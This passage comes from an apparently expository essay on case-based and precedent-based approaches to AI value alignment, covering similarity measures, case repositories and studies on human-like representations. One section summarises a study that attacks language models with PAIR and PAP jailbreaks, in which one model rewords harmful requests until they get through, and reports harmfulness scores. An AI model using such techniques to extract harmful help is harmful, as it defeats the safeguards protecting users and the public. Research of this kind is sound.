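where $u(r)$ is the utility of the result, and takes the act with the highest value. The sum covers only the cases in which the agent took that act.

Suppose the robot has to put away a scarf. It has put similar items in the drawer twice, once with a result worth 3 (similarity 0.8) and once with a result worth −5 (similarity 0.4), so the drawer scores 3 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.4 = 0.4. It has used the closet once, for a result worth 1 (similarity 0.9), so the closet scores 0.9. It has never tried the shelf, so the shelf scores 0. The robot picks the closet because it has the highest score.

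In *Case-Based Optimization* (1996), Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the default value of zero for an untried act as an aspiration level. If some acts reach it, the agent chooses among those and doesn't experiment with the rest. The robot could therefore keep using the closet indefinitely, even if the owner would much prefer the shelf. If its designers raise the aspiration level by 2, every remembered result loses 2 points. The drawer falls to −2.0 and the closet to −0.9, so the robot tries the shelf, which is still at 0.

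Because the formula adds results instead of averaging them, it also favours habit. Ten equally similar cases with a result of 1 each outweigh a single case with a result of 5.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, which *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT* (2021) restates in part, treat each act as a record of results in past problems. In plain words, they are:

- The agent can compare any two acts whose records don't overlap. Real records never do, since the agent took only one act on each occasion.
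- Better results never count against an act.
- Tiny changes in the results don't overturn a clear preference.
- If one record beats a second, and a third beats a fourth, then the first and third added together beat the second and fourth added together.
- The relevance of one past problem compared with another doesn't depend on what else is in memory.

The first four conditions make the agent act as if it used a weighted sum, whatever its memory contains. The last makes the similarity function the same for every memory. This is hard for a learning robot to satisfy, because a few new cases may teach it that dampness matters, and some old cases then become more relevant than others that used to count equally.

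In expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, the agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world. Gilboa and Schmeidler emphasise in their 1992 working paper that case-based theory takes neither probabilities nor states as given. This might help a robot whose list of possible states is about to change, but the theory still takes problems and a similarity function as given, and the robot can compare problems only through its own descriptions of them.

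The original formula scores an act only by its own past results, so success with hangers wouldn't make the robot more likely to try a hook. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) relaxed this in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* by also counting the results of similar acts. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, went further and modelled an agent that gives weight to both general theories and remembered cases.

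### From moral dilemmas to case repositories

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani et al., 2008) describes MoralDM, an early system built to model how people respond to moral dilemmas. MoralDM translated a dilemma from simplified English into formal statements and applied rules about consequences and about values that people refuse to trade. It also compared the dilemma with ones it had already solved, and its performance improved as it accumulated more of them.

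It compared cases using the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that lines up the relations in two descriptions. Two dilemmas can match because both involve harming one person to save others, even if one is about a train and the other about a lifeboat. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues explain that this differs from ordinary reminding, since experiments show that people mostly recall cases with similar surface details, although they easily see the deeper parallel when shown both cases. Such a matcher will still miss a parallel if its formal vocabulary has no relation for it.

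Language models made it possible to keep cases as ordinary text. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a process for building up a store of such cases and tried parts of it on legal advice:

1. They collected 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be.
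2. They held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed which of five kinds of answer would suit each case. The options were a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice with facts, and a follow-up question. The experts named the features that affected their choice, which for the game company included whether any players were children and whether the advertisers also collected data.
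3. They had GPT-4 write new versions of a case that differed along one of those features. For the advertisers, it produced one version in which they collect nothing, one in which they collect data separately, and one in which they share it with the company.
4. They designed a task in which members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each answer is, and another in which they repair badly written cases.

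The result is a set of questions with verdicts on the possible answers. Feng and colleagues point out that the set isn't tied to any particular AI model, so its owners could use it with a different one. The researchers didn't train a model on it or test whether it improved a model's answers.

### What the newer experiments found

Chen and Zhang, two members of the same group, ran such a test on other material. *Case Law Grounding* (2023; final conference version 2025) compared past decisions with written rules as guides to new decisions. One task was to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of posts as two groups of people with different experiences of toxic content would.

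For each new item, the system retrieved the 15 past items with the nearest embeddings. A person or a language model then judged which of these were precedents, and the verdicts on those precedents determined the decision. In four of the five groups, this method matched the group's actual decisions significantly more often than applying the rules did. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The exception was a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents had less to clarify there because the moderators were lenient towards ambiguous posts.

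The 95 human participants also gave a final verdict after looking through the precedents, which they didn't have to follow. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on the rules. People could evidently pick out the relevant cases, but then didn't decide in line with them. In the forum about disputes, by contrast, only the free verdicts were significantly better than the rule-based ones.

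The comparison somewhat favoured the precedents, because they were samples of the same kind of decisions used in the test, while the rules were whatever guidelines already existed. A community with a long record of decisions has that advantage in practice. But the experiment doesn't show that cases would work better than rules carefully written from the same record.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, studied requests that a language model should refuse. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through detailed safety rules before it answers. Jin and colleagues gave three open models from 2024 either no such instructions, a long set of rules, or a few simple rules with illustrative cases. They then attacked the models in two ways. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording a harmful request until it gets through, and PAP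 uses persuasive phrasing. The scores below measure how much harmful help the model gave, so lower is better:

| Model and attack | No instructions | Long rules | Simple rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | 38.4 | 63.8 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | 16.5 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, PAIR | 31.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, PAP | 35.5 | 42.0 | 32.3 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 69.3 | 41.2 | 38.5 |
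| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 40.3 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

Cases did better than long rules every time, often by only a few points. But in three of the four LLaMA rows, the model with cases gave more harmful help than the same model with no instructions. Only Deepthought, which reasons step by step before answering, clearly benefited. The version with cases also had far fewer rules, which may account for part of the gain.

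They then trained two of the models on 500 requests, with reasoning based either on the rules or on the cases, and tested them without any special instructions. Under PAIR, LLaMA-3-8B scored 33.9 after training on rules and 27.5 after training on cases, but for Deepthought the scores were 67.5 and 66.0. The case-trained models were also more helpful with harmless requests than the rule-trained ones. This half of the work is an example of fitting, because the trained model has no cases to consult when it answers. The result suggests that cases make good training material, but it doesn't show whether retrieval would have done better.

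### Fitting and retrieval compared

Retrieval can start from a single case and, as Poole and Mackworth note, needs little preparation. But it needs a stored case reasonably near every situation that will come up. In Chen and Zhang's experiments, accuracy levelled off after three retrieved cases in some groups and was still rising at ten in another. With only one or three cases, accuracy was unpredictable. Fitting usually needs more verdicts before its weights settle, but it can then extend a pattern beyond them, as the straight line did for the messy rooms. It needs fewer if it starts from a pretrained network, and Jin and colleagues' 500 examples were enough to change how their models behaved.

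Retrieval is also easier to inspect. The robot can show the owner the two black shirts that led it to choose the closet, and she can say that one of them was a bad comparison. A neural network reward model gives her only a number. If the retrieval system measures similarity with embeddings, though, she can see which cases the robot used but not why they counted as similar.

When verdicts conflict, both methods tend to produce something in between. The Bradley-Terry model turns disagreement into odds closer to even. The weighted average turns a 10 and a 0 from equally similar cases into a 5, which may be a verdict that nobody would give. Lawyers would ask what distinguishes the two cases, and some systems do something similar. In 2016, Čyras, Satoh and Toni proposed a method in which a case can defeat a less specific one that had the opposite outcome. If the new shirt is damp and black, a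 case in which a damp black shirt went on the drying rack defeats one in which a black shirt went in the closet. If the new shirt is dry, the damp-shirt case is irrelevant. Their method requires somebody to break every case down into factors such as *damp*. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) leaves the old cases as text and gives each one a language-model agent that judges whether it bears on the new case, so only the new case needs factors. The results favour keeping the formal argument structure alongside the language model, especially as the number of factors grows.

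The methods differ most in how they handle a single wrong verdict. If the owner meant to give the second room 8 but typed 3, she can correct the stored case, and the present room's score immediately rises from 7.5 to 8. Scores for rooms unlike the second one hardly change. If one of the ten evenings with the shirts was a slip, the hung shirt should lead by 1.39 instead of 0.85, but the robot must be retrained on all ten to correct this. If it has discarded them, she can only add new comparisons until they outweigh the mistake. But an error that nobody notices can do more harm in a case base. A robot that consults only the nearest case will repeat a wrong verdict in every situation closest to that case, while fitting would dilute the error among the other verdicts.

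This works only if the case base keeps all its cases. Poole and Mackworth describe saving space by deleting any case whose neighbours would give the same recommendation. That is harmless while the descriptions stay the same. But if the robot later learns to tell worn shirts from clean ones, the shirt it deleted as a duplicate may have been the only worn one. A complete store also lets developers fit a new reward model on a different base model, which they can't do from the old weights alone.

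### Cases beside written principles

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, draws on law to argue for using cases together with principles. He mainly criticises Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge its own answers against a written list of principles. A principle such as "be fair" leaves the model to decide what fairness means, and it will rely on whatever the word meant in its training data. Caputo cites an experiment by Kundu and colleagues, who replaced the list with little more than an instruction to do what is good for humanity. This worked surprisingly well, but they warned that the model's interpretation would depend on culture, language and era. Decided cases tie a word like "fair" to particular outcomes, much as court decisions clarify a vague statute, so developers have a better idea of what they've asked for.

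He takes another reason from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people can often agree on the outcome of a case even when they would never agree on a theory. Two citizens might both want an online service to treat children differently from adults, one because children are vulnerable and the other out of respect for parents. A case base can record the outcome without settling whose reason is right.

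Cases alone can mislead because, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed, the customs that express a value can change while the value stays the same. Removing a hat shows piety in one place, and covering the head shows it in another. A robot with a hundred examples from the first place would get the second exactly wrong. Caputo therefore recommends a written principle with examples from many cultures and periods, so that the model can learn what the examples have in common.

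The harder objection, which Sunstein raised himself, is that cases give no guidance until something determines which cases are alike. Any two things are similar in infinitely many ways, so anyone who reasons by analogy "needs a theory of relevant similarities and differences", and analogy can't supply one. For example, a damp black shirt resembles a dry black shirt in colour and a damp towel in dampness, and the verdicts on the dry shirt and the towel don't determine which resemblance should count.

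One of Sunstein's two replies was that general principles are no better, since a judge can stretch a broad principle to reach almost any result. His example was *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Sunstein thought Justice Holmes had reasoned from a sweeping idea of public welfare without testing it against more modest principles that would have explained the same precedents. This is a fair point against relying on principles alone, but it doesn't provide a way to decide which cases are alike.

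The other reply is that firm judgements about particular cases deserve priority over theory, and that low-level principles emerge as people make those judgements fit together. This is more persuasive for judges than for robots, because a judge already shares with the people in her courtroom a rough sense that a driver's speed matters and his shirt colour doesn't, while a robot has only the sense of relevance that its training or its designers gave it. Sunstein later conceded that some theory is necessary, though he still thought that analogy drove the law.

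Caputo finds the same gap in the case repositories. The cases vary only in features the experts thought of, so a consideration that none of them mentioned will not appear as a difference between two cases. He considers it impracticable for a model to discover the relevant features from the verdicts alone, because that would take too many cases. He suggests that members of the public choose the principles, judge examples that a language model generates from them, and debate which similarities should count. He has since begun working with Feng's group, but the article reports no trial of the idea. Chen and Zhang's experiments included no such debate. An embedding model narrowed each community's past decisions to 15, and lower-ranked precedents never reached the person or language model making the choice.

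## Setting the similarity measure

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman complained before Sunstein did that any two things are alike in some way. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack".

His most general argument is that counting shared properties can't measure how alike two things are if any grouping of things counts as a property. In a world of three things, any two belong together to two groups, the pair and the trio. In a world of $n$ things, any two share $2^{n-2}$ groups. Every pair has the same count, so by this measure a black shirt is as similar to a teapot as to another black shirt.

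The counting argument relies on a very generous definition of a property, since few people would accept "being either this shirt or that teapot" as one. But anyone who shortens the list has to choose which properties matter, and Goodman argued that this choice varies with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in, the pilot cares about a bag's weight, while the passenger cares about its owner and destination. He also imagined three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with bright red. The two colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is dyed water, so a thirsty person would group it with the colourless water.

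He added that once somebody names the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing, because two shirts that are similar in being black are just two black shirts. That is a fair complaint about philosophers who use similarity to explain things. A robot still needs the notion, since its cases match partly on one feature and partly on another, and it has to add up the partial matches. To add them up, it needs to know which respects count and how much.

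### Two verdicts and opposite answers

For example, an assistant that handles a family's messages receives one from a teenager about a medical problem, and it has to decide whether it may pass the message to a parent. Its case base holds two verdicts: it must not give an employee's medical data to an employer (case A, −1), and it may give a toddler's location to a parent (case B, +1).

The designers chose two features: the relationship between the person and the recipient, and the sensitivity of the information. Case A differs from the new case by 1 on relationship and matches it on sensitivity. Case B matches on relationship and differs by 1 on sensitivity. A common formula turns such differences into a similarity:

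$$s = \exp\Big(-\sum_f w_f\, d_f^2\Big)$$

Here $d_f$ is the difference on feature $f$ and $w_f$ is the weight of that feature. Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and the number shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. With the similarity-weighted average from the discussion of retrieval, the weights alone give these results:

| Weight on relationship | Weight on sensitivity | Similarity to A (refuse) | Similarity to B (allow) | Score |
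|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | +0.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.46 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.05 | +0.91 |

A heavy weight on relationship makes the employer case seem distant, so the assistant follows the toddler case and passes the message on. A heavy weight on sensitivity has the opposite effect. The last row triples both weights from the first row, keeping their proportions the same. The nearer case then dominates, so the assistant looks far more certain on the same evidence.

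### Weights by hand

The easiest way to get weights is to have somebody who knows the subject write them down, which needs no examples. A privacy lawyer might give relationship a weight of 2 because she thinks who receives the information matters most. She also has to pick the features and turn each one into a number, and she can easily make mistakes there without noticing.

Poole and Mackworth warn that stretching a feature's scale makes the feature more important. Suppose the lawyer sets her weights at 2 and 1, but a programmer records sensitivity on a scale twice as fine. The toddler case now differs by 2 instead of 1, so its squared difference is 4. The score falls from +0.46 to −0.76, even though nobody has changed a verdict or a weight.

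Which stored example is nearest also depends on how the system combines differences across features. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Mechanisms for Case-Based Reasoning* (Cunningham, 2008) gives an example in which one point differs from the query by 4 on a single feature, and another differs by 3 on each of two features. If the system adds the differences, the first point is nearer, at 4 against 6. If it adds their cubes and takes the cube root, the second is nearer, at 3.78 against 4. Although a lawyer probably has no opinion about the formula, she may well have one about whether a single large difference should outweigh two moderate ones.

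"Relationship" isn't a quantity in the first place, so "differs by 1" hides a further decision. One option that Cunningham describes, which comes from Wu and Palmer, is to arrange the possible values in a tree. If $N$ is the number of steps from the root down to the lowest branch that two values share, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the steps from there down to each value, their similarity is

$$\frac{2N}{N_1 + N_2 + 2N}$$

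The similarity measure depends on how the ontology is arranged, even when everyone agrees about the families and workplaces in it. If "parent" and "grandparent" are under "family", "employer" is under "workplace", and both branches are directly under the root, the similarity is 0.5 between parent and grandparent and 0 between parent and employer. If a programmer inserts a level called "people the person knows" above both branches, the similarities rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

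The two features here also leave out age, although many people would think the age difference between a toddler and a teenager matters.

### Weights from verdicts

Poole and Mackworth also describe a way to learn the weights from the case base. The system hides one case, predicts its verdict from all the others, and repeats this for every case. It then keeps the weights with the smallest total error, called the leave-one-out error.

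This needs enough labelled cases for each hidden one to have useful neighbours. Two are not enough, because if the assistant hides case A, only case B remains, and the assistant predicts +1 whatever the weights are.

Add a case C, in which an employer asks where an employee is. It differs from A only on sensitivity and from B only on relationship. The assistant compares the two settings of the weights by adding up the squared errors:

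| Verdict on C | Error with relationship 2, sensitivity 1 | Error with relationship 1, sensitivity 2 | Score of the teenager's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4.35 | 6.43 | +0.33 |
| Allow | 6.43 | 4.35 | −0.33 |

The verdict on whether an employer may know an employee's location decides whether the assistant gives a parent the message about a teenager's health. If the employer may not know the location, both employer cases have the same verdict, so the recipient seems to matter more than sensitivity, and the assistant gives the parent the message. If the employer may know it, the two location cases have the same verdict instead, so sensitivity seems to matter more, and the assistant keeps the message from the parent.

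This is partly reasonable, because the third verdict is evidence of what the person making the rulings cares about, but it is weak evidence. If the assistant could choose any weights, then after a refusal in case C it would raise the weight on relationship without limit, since every increase slightly reduces the error. It would end up almost certain about the teenager from only three cases. The designers need many more cases, and they usually need to penalise extreme weights as well. The method also can't learn that age matters if the records don't include it.

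An agent that keeps acting could learn from results instead of hidden verdicts. For example, a language-model agent could retrieve a few past cases before each task and, if the task goes well, become more likely to retrieve similar cases again. Nobody has to label anything, which is convenient when the agent has thousands of past tasks. But the agent learns which cases help it succeed by its developers' standard. If that standard is task completion, precedents for passing messages on will tend to look more useful than precedents for withholding them, even where withholding is right.

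### Asking people what is alike

Metric learning trains the encoder itself, rather than only weighting a fixed list of features. A common training loss uses three cases at a time: an anchor $x_A$, a case $x_P$ that should be close to it, and a case $x_N$ that should be further away.

$$L = \max\big(d(x_A,x_P) - d(x_A,x_N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

The margin $\alpha$ sets how much further away $x_N$ has to be. Suppose the margin is 1, and the encoder puts the teenager's message at a distance of 2 from the toddler case and 1 from the employee case. If the toddler case should be closer, the loss is 2. Training then moves the embeddings until the toddler case is nearer by at least 1.

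Setting the similarity measure requires a way to decide which cases belong together. One convenient way is to group cases by verdict, but cases with the same verdict can have different reasons behind them. For example, an assistant might refuse to send a manager his employee's diagnosis because it is private, and refuse to send him a joke because it is two in the morning. Pulling those cases together teaches the encoder to ignore the difference between the two reasons.

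In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge similarity instead. Their opening example is again a home robot carrying a mug of coffee. Some days its owner wants the mug kept low over the table because it is her favourite and might fall. On other days, steam from a meal confuses the robot's sensors, so she wants the mug well clear of the table. Her preferences change, but the features she judges by stay the same. To learn such features, they showed people three robot movements at a time and asked which two were most alike. They trained an encoder on the answers, using each of the two similar movements in turn as the anchor. The robot could then use this encoder to learn different people's reward functions from ordinary preference comparisons.

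They first tested this in simulation, with a program answering the questions using four known features. One environment was a small grid, and the other had a robot arm whose raw input for each movement was a list of 2,037 numbers. The encoder captured the four features better than encoders trained without human input or only on the robot's tasks, and the reward functions built on it generalised better. With real people, the advantage was statistically significant but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues attributed this partly to the interface, which made it hard to analyse the arm's movements. Some people also struggled to weigh one feature against another, so their preferences may have influenced answers that were supposed to be independent of them.

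Multidimensional scaling is an older method from psychology for using such judgements. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, recommend it to builders of case-based systems. People rate how alike the two items in each pair are, and a statistical procedure arranges the items as points whose distances match the ratings as closely as possible. The method doesn't require anyone to name the features beforehand, but it may be unclear what an axis stands for.

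Rating the similarity of every pair of cases also takes a lot of work. Fifty cases make 1,225 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. One way to reduce the number of ratings is to ask whether a case is closer to one stored case or to another. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, cite a result by Jamieson and Nowak that the minimum number of such answers needed to place a new item exactly among $n$ old ones in $d$ dimensions grows in proportion to $d \log n$, so a much larger store needs only a few more questions per item. Still, each new case arrives without any judgements, so either people have to supply them or an encoder has to estimate them.

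### Relations and paradigm cases

The assistant could also match relations, using structure mapping as MoralDM did. It might store case A as "the employer has power over the employee, and the information adds to that power" and case B as "the parent protects the child, and the information helps the parent do so". A matcher would then check which pattern fits the teenager and her parent.

This needs no ratings of similarity, but a person or a language model has to write out the relations in every case, and which relations they include can determine the answer. If the description includes the fact that the parent protects the teenager, the toddler case fits. If it includes the fact that the parent can punish her, the employer case fits. Both facts may be true, so Goodman's problem remains in the choice of relations. Cunningham notes that measures based on the effort of turning one structure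 into another also tend to need a lot of computation, which is a practical concern for large case bases.

The philosopher Martin Peterson would rely on a few well-chosen cases. He uses Peter Gärdenfors's idea of a conceptual space, in which distance represents similarity. Each moral principle has a paradigm case, and a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm is nearest. The assistant could use case A as the paradigm of confidentiality and case B as the paradigm of parental care.

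The method needs few verdicts, and people are more likely to agree about paradigms than about borderline cases. But it also needs distances, which still have to come from one of the other methods, and it turns a gradual measure into sharp borders. With weights of 2 and 1, the teenager's message falls under parental care. With weights of 1.49 and 1.51, it falls under confidentiality, even though the two paradigms are almost equally far away in that setting. An assistant that uses paradigms should therefore report how close the second-nearest one was.

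### Human similarity and human values

People's similarity judgements are expensive to collect, so it matters whether they help a machine learn values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a system learns values better when it has higher representational alignment with people, which is the degree to which its judgements of what is similar match theirs. They later extended the work to newer models such as GPT-4o.

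One study used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 on morality, and other groups of 20 rated the actions on nine more scales, including honesty, fairness and how enjoyable the action was. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

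The learner itself was simple. It received a table of similarities between actions, called a kernel, which it couldn't alter. It used the table to predict ratings:

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ lists the ratings seen so far, $K_*$ holds the similarities between the new action and the old ones, and $K$ holds the similarities among the old ones. The formula resembles the similarity-weighted average, but $K^{-1}$ stops near-duplicates from counting twice. If two old actions each have a rating of 1 and a similarity of 0.5 to the new one, the prediction is 1 when the old actions are unrelated to each other and about 0.5 when they are almost identical.

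Wynn and colleagues worked out which mistakes in the similarity table should affect predictions most. Suppose the correct similarity is 0.6 between a new action and each of two old ones, and 0.5 between the old ones, and both old actions have a value of 1. The prediction is then 0.8. A learner that uses 0.4 instead of 0.6 predicts 0.53, while one that makes an equally large mistake about the old pair, using 0.3 instead of 0.5, predicts 0.92. The first mistake shifts the prediction more than twice as far. Their algebra relies on strong simplifications, such as equal similarities throughout, but it is plausible that accuracy matters most for the similarities between new cases and old ones.

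Next, they ran more than 2,300 simulations with invented morality scores, using three kernel methods: support vector regression, kernel regression and Gaussian process regression. They started with a perfect similarity table and corrupted it by varying amounts. Alignment correlated with average reward at 0.75, 0.71 and 0.65 for the three methods, and with the number of immoral actions at −0.80, −0.75 and −0.70. Below a certain level of alignment, the learner did worse than one with no similarity table. The correlations are not surprising, because the perfect table was derived directly from the morality scores the learner had to predict.

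The test with human ratings doesn't have that flaw, because people rated similarity without being told about any particular value. Wynn and colleagues took similarity tables from 16 embedding models and four versions of GPT. They did 100 runs for each language model. In each run, the learner trained on 25 of the 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it saw ten of them, chose one, and received a slightly noisy version of its human rating. It chose by Thompson sampling, which favours promising actions but also tries uncertain ones. Then it stopped learning and chose among the other 25 actions, which it had never tried. Wynn and colleagues counted any action rated under 50 as bad.

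The table gives the rank correlation of each result with the model's alignment. If human-like similarity helps, the correlations should be positive for ratings and negative for bad actions.

| Human value | Rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Rating on new actions | Bad actions, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
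| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

The two columns for new actions contain the best evidence. In nine of the ten rows, learners with more human-like similarity measures chose better-rated actions and fewer bad ones. As expected from the algebra, the similarities between old and new actions mattered most. For morality, alignment on those pairs alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the rating on new actions, compared with 0.50 for alignment on pairs of old actions.

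The results for safety during learning are mixed. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, better-aligned learners took more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad actions had ratings just under 50, while severely bad ones became much rarer. That is a reasonable defence, but it also shows how much the result depends on the cutoff for a bad action.

Difficulty is the exception on new actions, with a correlation of −0.24. The paper reports no significant effect and suggests that people's abilities vary too much for them to agree on what is hard. But the correlation is about as strong as the 0.23 for enjoyability, which counts as significant, so it seems more likely that human-like similarity made the learner slightly worse. This is not very alarming, since "bad" on this scale only means easy, but it suggests that a general measure of similarity may not suit every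 kind of rating.

Wynn and colleagues also report that nearly all of these correlations have p-values below 0.0001. A correlation of 0.13 can't reach that level with 20 models, so they presumably counted each run as an independent data point. But a hundred runs with the same similarity table give little evidence of how a different table would perform. The models also differ in more than alignment, since GPT-4 is better at most things than Doc2Vec, an old embedding method. Agreement with people was modest throughout, from 0.06 for Doc2Vec to 0.40 for GPT-4.

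A follow-up by Wynn and colleagues addresses part of this. They gradually blended the human similarity table into each embedding model's table, and every model's results improved. Because only the similarities changed, this is better evidence that the similarities caused the improvement.

They also tried a deliberately silly reward, which was the number of characters in an action's description, rescaled to 0–100. They compared the human similarity table with one that rated descriptions of similar length as similar.

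| Reward | Similarity table | Average while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average on new actions | Bad actions, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Human | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |
| Morality | Human | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

During learning, each table did better on the reward that suited it. On new actions, the length table did slightly worse than the human table even when the reward was length. Wynn and colleagues traced this to a few unlucky splits of the actions and say that the length table usually matches or beats the human one in that case. The comparison shows that the human table isn't simply better at everything. But the length table is a weak control for learning morality, because nobody would expect character counts to help. A stronger control would be a table that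 captures the meaning of the actions well but groups them differently from how people do.

In the final experiment, nine language models chose actions directly, with the earlier ratings in the prompt. Most averaged less than one bad action per run, and the worst averaged about three. Alignment correlated with reward at only 0.10. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had already learned enough about ordinary morality that their similarity judgements hardly mattered for such an easy task.

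### High, low and middling alignment

In related work that did not involve values, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether human-like representations help a model learn a new category from a few examples. They compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements and found a U-shaped relation between a model's alignment with those judgements and how well it learned from few examples. Models with high alignment learned best, models with middling alignment learned worst, and models with low alignment came in between.

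Their explanation treats learning as a conversation. Alice can see a new object and tells Bob, over and over, which of two familiar objects it resembles more. If the two of them disagree about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons, each answer carries only

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of usable information. With no disagreement, $C$ is 1. At 10% disagreement it is 0.53, so Bob needs about 1.9 times as many answers. At 40% it is 0.03, and he needs 34 times as many. At 50% the answers tell him nothing. But at 90% he is back to needing 1.9 times as many, because if he knows that he and Alice nearly always disagree, he can reverse everything she tells him.

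The models did behave roughly like this, including when Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested them on unfamiliar kinds of picture. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models recognised 48% of sketches of everyday objects, the five least aligned 38%, and the five closest to the average 27%.

But it isn't clear that the theory explains the data. The low end of the theoretical curve describes a student who reliably gets similarity judgments backwards. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the curve by measuring how far each model was from the average model, rather than from 50% agreement. The low-alignment models may instead have performed well for reasons unrelated to how people judge similarity. One family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. The measured effect also shrank as the pictures became less like the ones used to measure alignment. It was smaller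 for photographs of clothes and smaller still for handwritten digits.

Partial alignment with human representations is a problem for value learning, because a developer who makes an unusual but capable encoder slightly more human-like might make it worse before it gets better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that where high alignment is out of reach, avoiding alignment altogether may work better. That is sensible advice for recognising pictures but harder to accept for verdicts, because if the assistant groups cases in ways that no person recognises, its owner has little hope of checking its precedents.

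### Whether people's similarity is the right kind

The case for copying people's sense of similarity is strongest when their judgement is what the system has to learn. Hahn and Chater point out that a system for diagnosing faults in steam engines can use any similarity measure that finds the fault, but a legal system should decide as a lawyer would, so it has to judge similarity roughly as lawyers do. Stored values resemble law in this respect. A parent who has ruled on the toddler's location expects the assistant to extend her ruling to cases she would consider similar.

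But people judge similarity from what they know at the time. Someone who looks at Goodman's three glasses will rate the water and the acid as alike, and an encoder trained on that rating would represent a drink and a poison as similar. An assistant with a chemical sensor should do better than its owner here. She wants it to use the similarity she would see if she knew the facts, which a survey doesn't measure directly.

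Survey answers also depend on the question. Wynn and colleagues asked people how *similar* two actions were but asked the GPT models how *related* they were. Paying a taxi driver and refusing to pay him are closely related, but anyone who cares about fairness would want the measure to place them far apart. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that similarity judgements also depend on the other items being compared. For example, adding a non-European country to a set can change how similar people find the European ones. The direction of the comparison may matter too. Hahn and Chater note that "butchers are like surgeons" compliments butchers, while "surgeons are like butchers" insults surgeons. They add that the measured asymmetries are fairly small, so a symmetric formula may be close enough. Shifts caused by context seem a bigger problem than asymmetry for a system that fixes its measure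 once and uses it everywhere.

Disagreement between people about similarity is a separate difficulty. Suppose half of a town weights relationship at 2 and sensitivity at 1, and the other half does the reverse. One half then scores the teenager's message at +0.46 and the other at −0.46. If a developer averages their similarity judgements, the score is 0, which matches neither half's view. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that the average of a large group may not represent anybody in it. Wynn and colleagues drew all their ratings from English speakers in the United States.

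Measuring each person separately would avoid averaging across people, but it would be tedious. Each participant in the similarity survey rated 140 pairs, so one person would have to fill in nearly nine surveys to cover every pair among 50 actions. The approach of Bobu and colleagues is more practical because it trains the encoder on everyone's answers and keeps only the preferences individual. It works if people notice the same features but value them differently, and less well if some people don't see a feature at all or can't keep their preferences out of their similarity judgments.

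Prejudice is harder to handle than disagreement, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that most people share. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that a model aligned with human representations may reflect or even amplify the social biases in them. This can happen even if every stored verdict is fair. Suppose that both features have a weight of 1.5, and that people tend to see teenage girls as more childlike than teenage boys. In the encoder trained on their judgements, a girl's message differs from the toddler case by 0.8, and a boy's otherwise identical message differs by 1.2. The girl's message scores +0.26, so her parents get it, but the boy's scores −0.32, so his parents don't.

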